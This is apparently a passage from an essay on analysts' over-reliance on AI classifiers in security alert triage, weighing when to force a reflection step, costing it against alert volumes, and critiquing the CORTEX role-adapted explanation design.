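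Over-reliance generally rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points between the first block and the last. In the single session, the time people spent on each biography also fell from about 24 seconds to 10. This looks like complacency, but short sessions did not clearly prevent the rise in over-reliance. Among people who had short sessions, over-reliance fell slightly without explanations and rose with them. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so the breaks may not have refreshed them. They might also have come to trust the AI simply through using it. Zhang and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

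Either cause would matter for analysts. A long series is a poor model of the work of an intelligence analyst who receives one drafted assessment a week, but a fairly good model of the work of someone who triages alerts all day. The alert analyst's employer could use its own logs to distinguish fatigue from growing trust. If her agreement with the classifier rises during each shift and drops back the next morning, fatigue is the likelier cause. If it keeps rising from week to week, she is probably coming to trust the classifier, and a break won't help.

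### Thirty seconds, 200 times a day

A 30-second wait on each alert would take an analyst with 200 alerts a day 100 minutes, about a fifth of an eight-hour shift, though the same wait seems minor in an experiment with 26 questions. Rastogi and colleagues cite an average of 3,832 alerts a day per security operations centre, 62% of which staff ignore. Forcing the wait on every one of those alerts would take nearly 32 hours of staff time a day, some of it spent on alerts that nobody then opens.

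The step therefore has to go where it does most good, and a rough calculation shows where that might be. Suppose forcing has the effects implied by the meal experiment, correcting 19 of every 100 decisions where the recommendation is wrong and spoiling 5 of every 100 where it is right. As before, a missed attack costs 9 and a needless escalation costs 1. If a needless escalation takes 20 minutes, 30 seconds of the analyst's time costs 0.025. Let w be the chance that the recommendation is wrong. When the classifier recommends closing an alert, the step pays if

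0.19 × 9 × w > 0.05 × 1 × (1 − w) + 0.025, or w > 4%

When it recommends escalating, a correction saves only a needless escalation, while a spoiled decision misses an attack. The step then pays if

0.19 × 1 × w > 0.05 × 9 × (1 − w) + 0.025, or w > 74%

Analysts won't respond exactly as the people looking at meals did, but the difference between the thresholds comes mostly from the costs. That difference is a reason to force a step before analysts close doubtful alerts, but rarely before they escalate them. A team that reinvestigates a sample of its closed alerts, as suggested in the last section, could find out which kinds have an error rate above 4%. If 30 of the day's 200 alerts were of those kinds, the step would take 15 minutes in total.

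The company's own installers would also qualify. In the earlier example, only 4% of in-house files that scored 0.91 were malicious, so a recommendation to escalate one was wrong 96% of the time. A required question such as "Is this file in the build log?" would be better here than a general request to reflect, because the answer can settle the case. It would also be better than a blank pause, which the analyst might spend on another alert.

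Buçinca and colleagues likewise propose forcing people to think only in the small share of cases where doing so should substantially improve the decision. Spillner and colleagues suggest asking people for a first answer only when the system's confidence is low. Neither team tested its suggestion. Asking only when confidence is low would also miss the installer, because the classifier was confidently wrong about it.

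Showing explanations only on request takes the least of the analyst's time. But the people who request them mostly have some doubt already, and an analyst who is wrongly sure has no reason to click. The incident responders at Sandia left most explanations closed for other reasons, including inconvenient software. Cau and Spano report that in their earlier experiment with explanations on request, no type of explanation significantly reduced over-reliance.

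### Detail matched to role

Interviews by Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the right amount of detail depends on the analyst's job and the stage of the work. Participants said they skipped long explanations during urgent triage but wanted more detail when they wrote reports or reconstructed an attack. Some experienced analysts had little use for step-by-step guidance but thought it could help new colleagues.

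The researchers propose a design called CORTEX that would adjust explanations to the analyst's role and access rights, the severity of the alert, and the panels she usually opens or skips. For a suspicious outgoing connection, a triage analyst would see one line naming the known malicious address, with advice to quarantine the machine and escalate. If she escalated, an incident responder would see a timeline connecting the alert to earlier failed logins, and could open the feature attributions. Hughes and colleagues proposed layered briefings for government officials on the same principle.

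CORTEX also relies on a "trust–explainability curve", on which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls when there is too much. The researchers drew the curve by coding interview statements for trust and complexity and averaging the scores. The curve therefore summarises analysts' stated preferences, and a design at its peak would maximise stated trust, whether or not the alert was right.

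There is little evidence that the design works. Besides the faster triage reported earlier, mental workload was 18% lower in a simulated test with ten alerts, and participants matched their trust to the model's confidence 82% of the time, compared with 64% for basic explanations. The paper reports neither the number of participants nor a statistical test for these results. Matching trust to the model's confidence helps only if that confidence is well calibrated.

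Short summaries are particularly risky in triage, because triage analysts make most of the dismissals that nobody reviews, and this design would show them the least evidence. If the software also learned to hide panels that busy analysts skip, it might hide the date of a listing or the source behind two matching alerts. A trial could test this by randomly giving triage analysts the short or full version, then reinvestigating a sample of the alerts they closed to see which version led them to miss more attacks.
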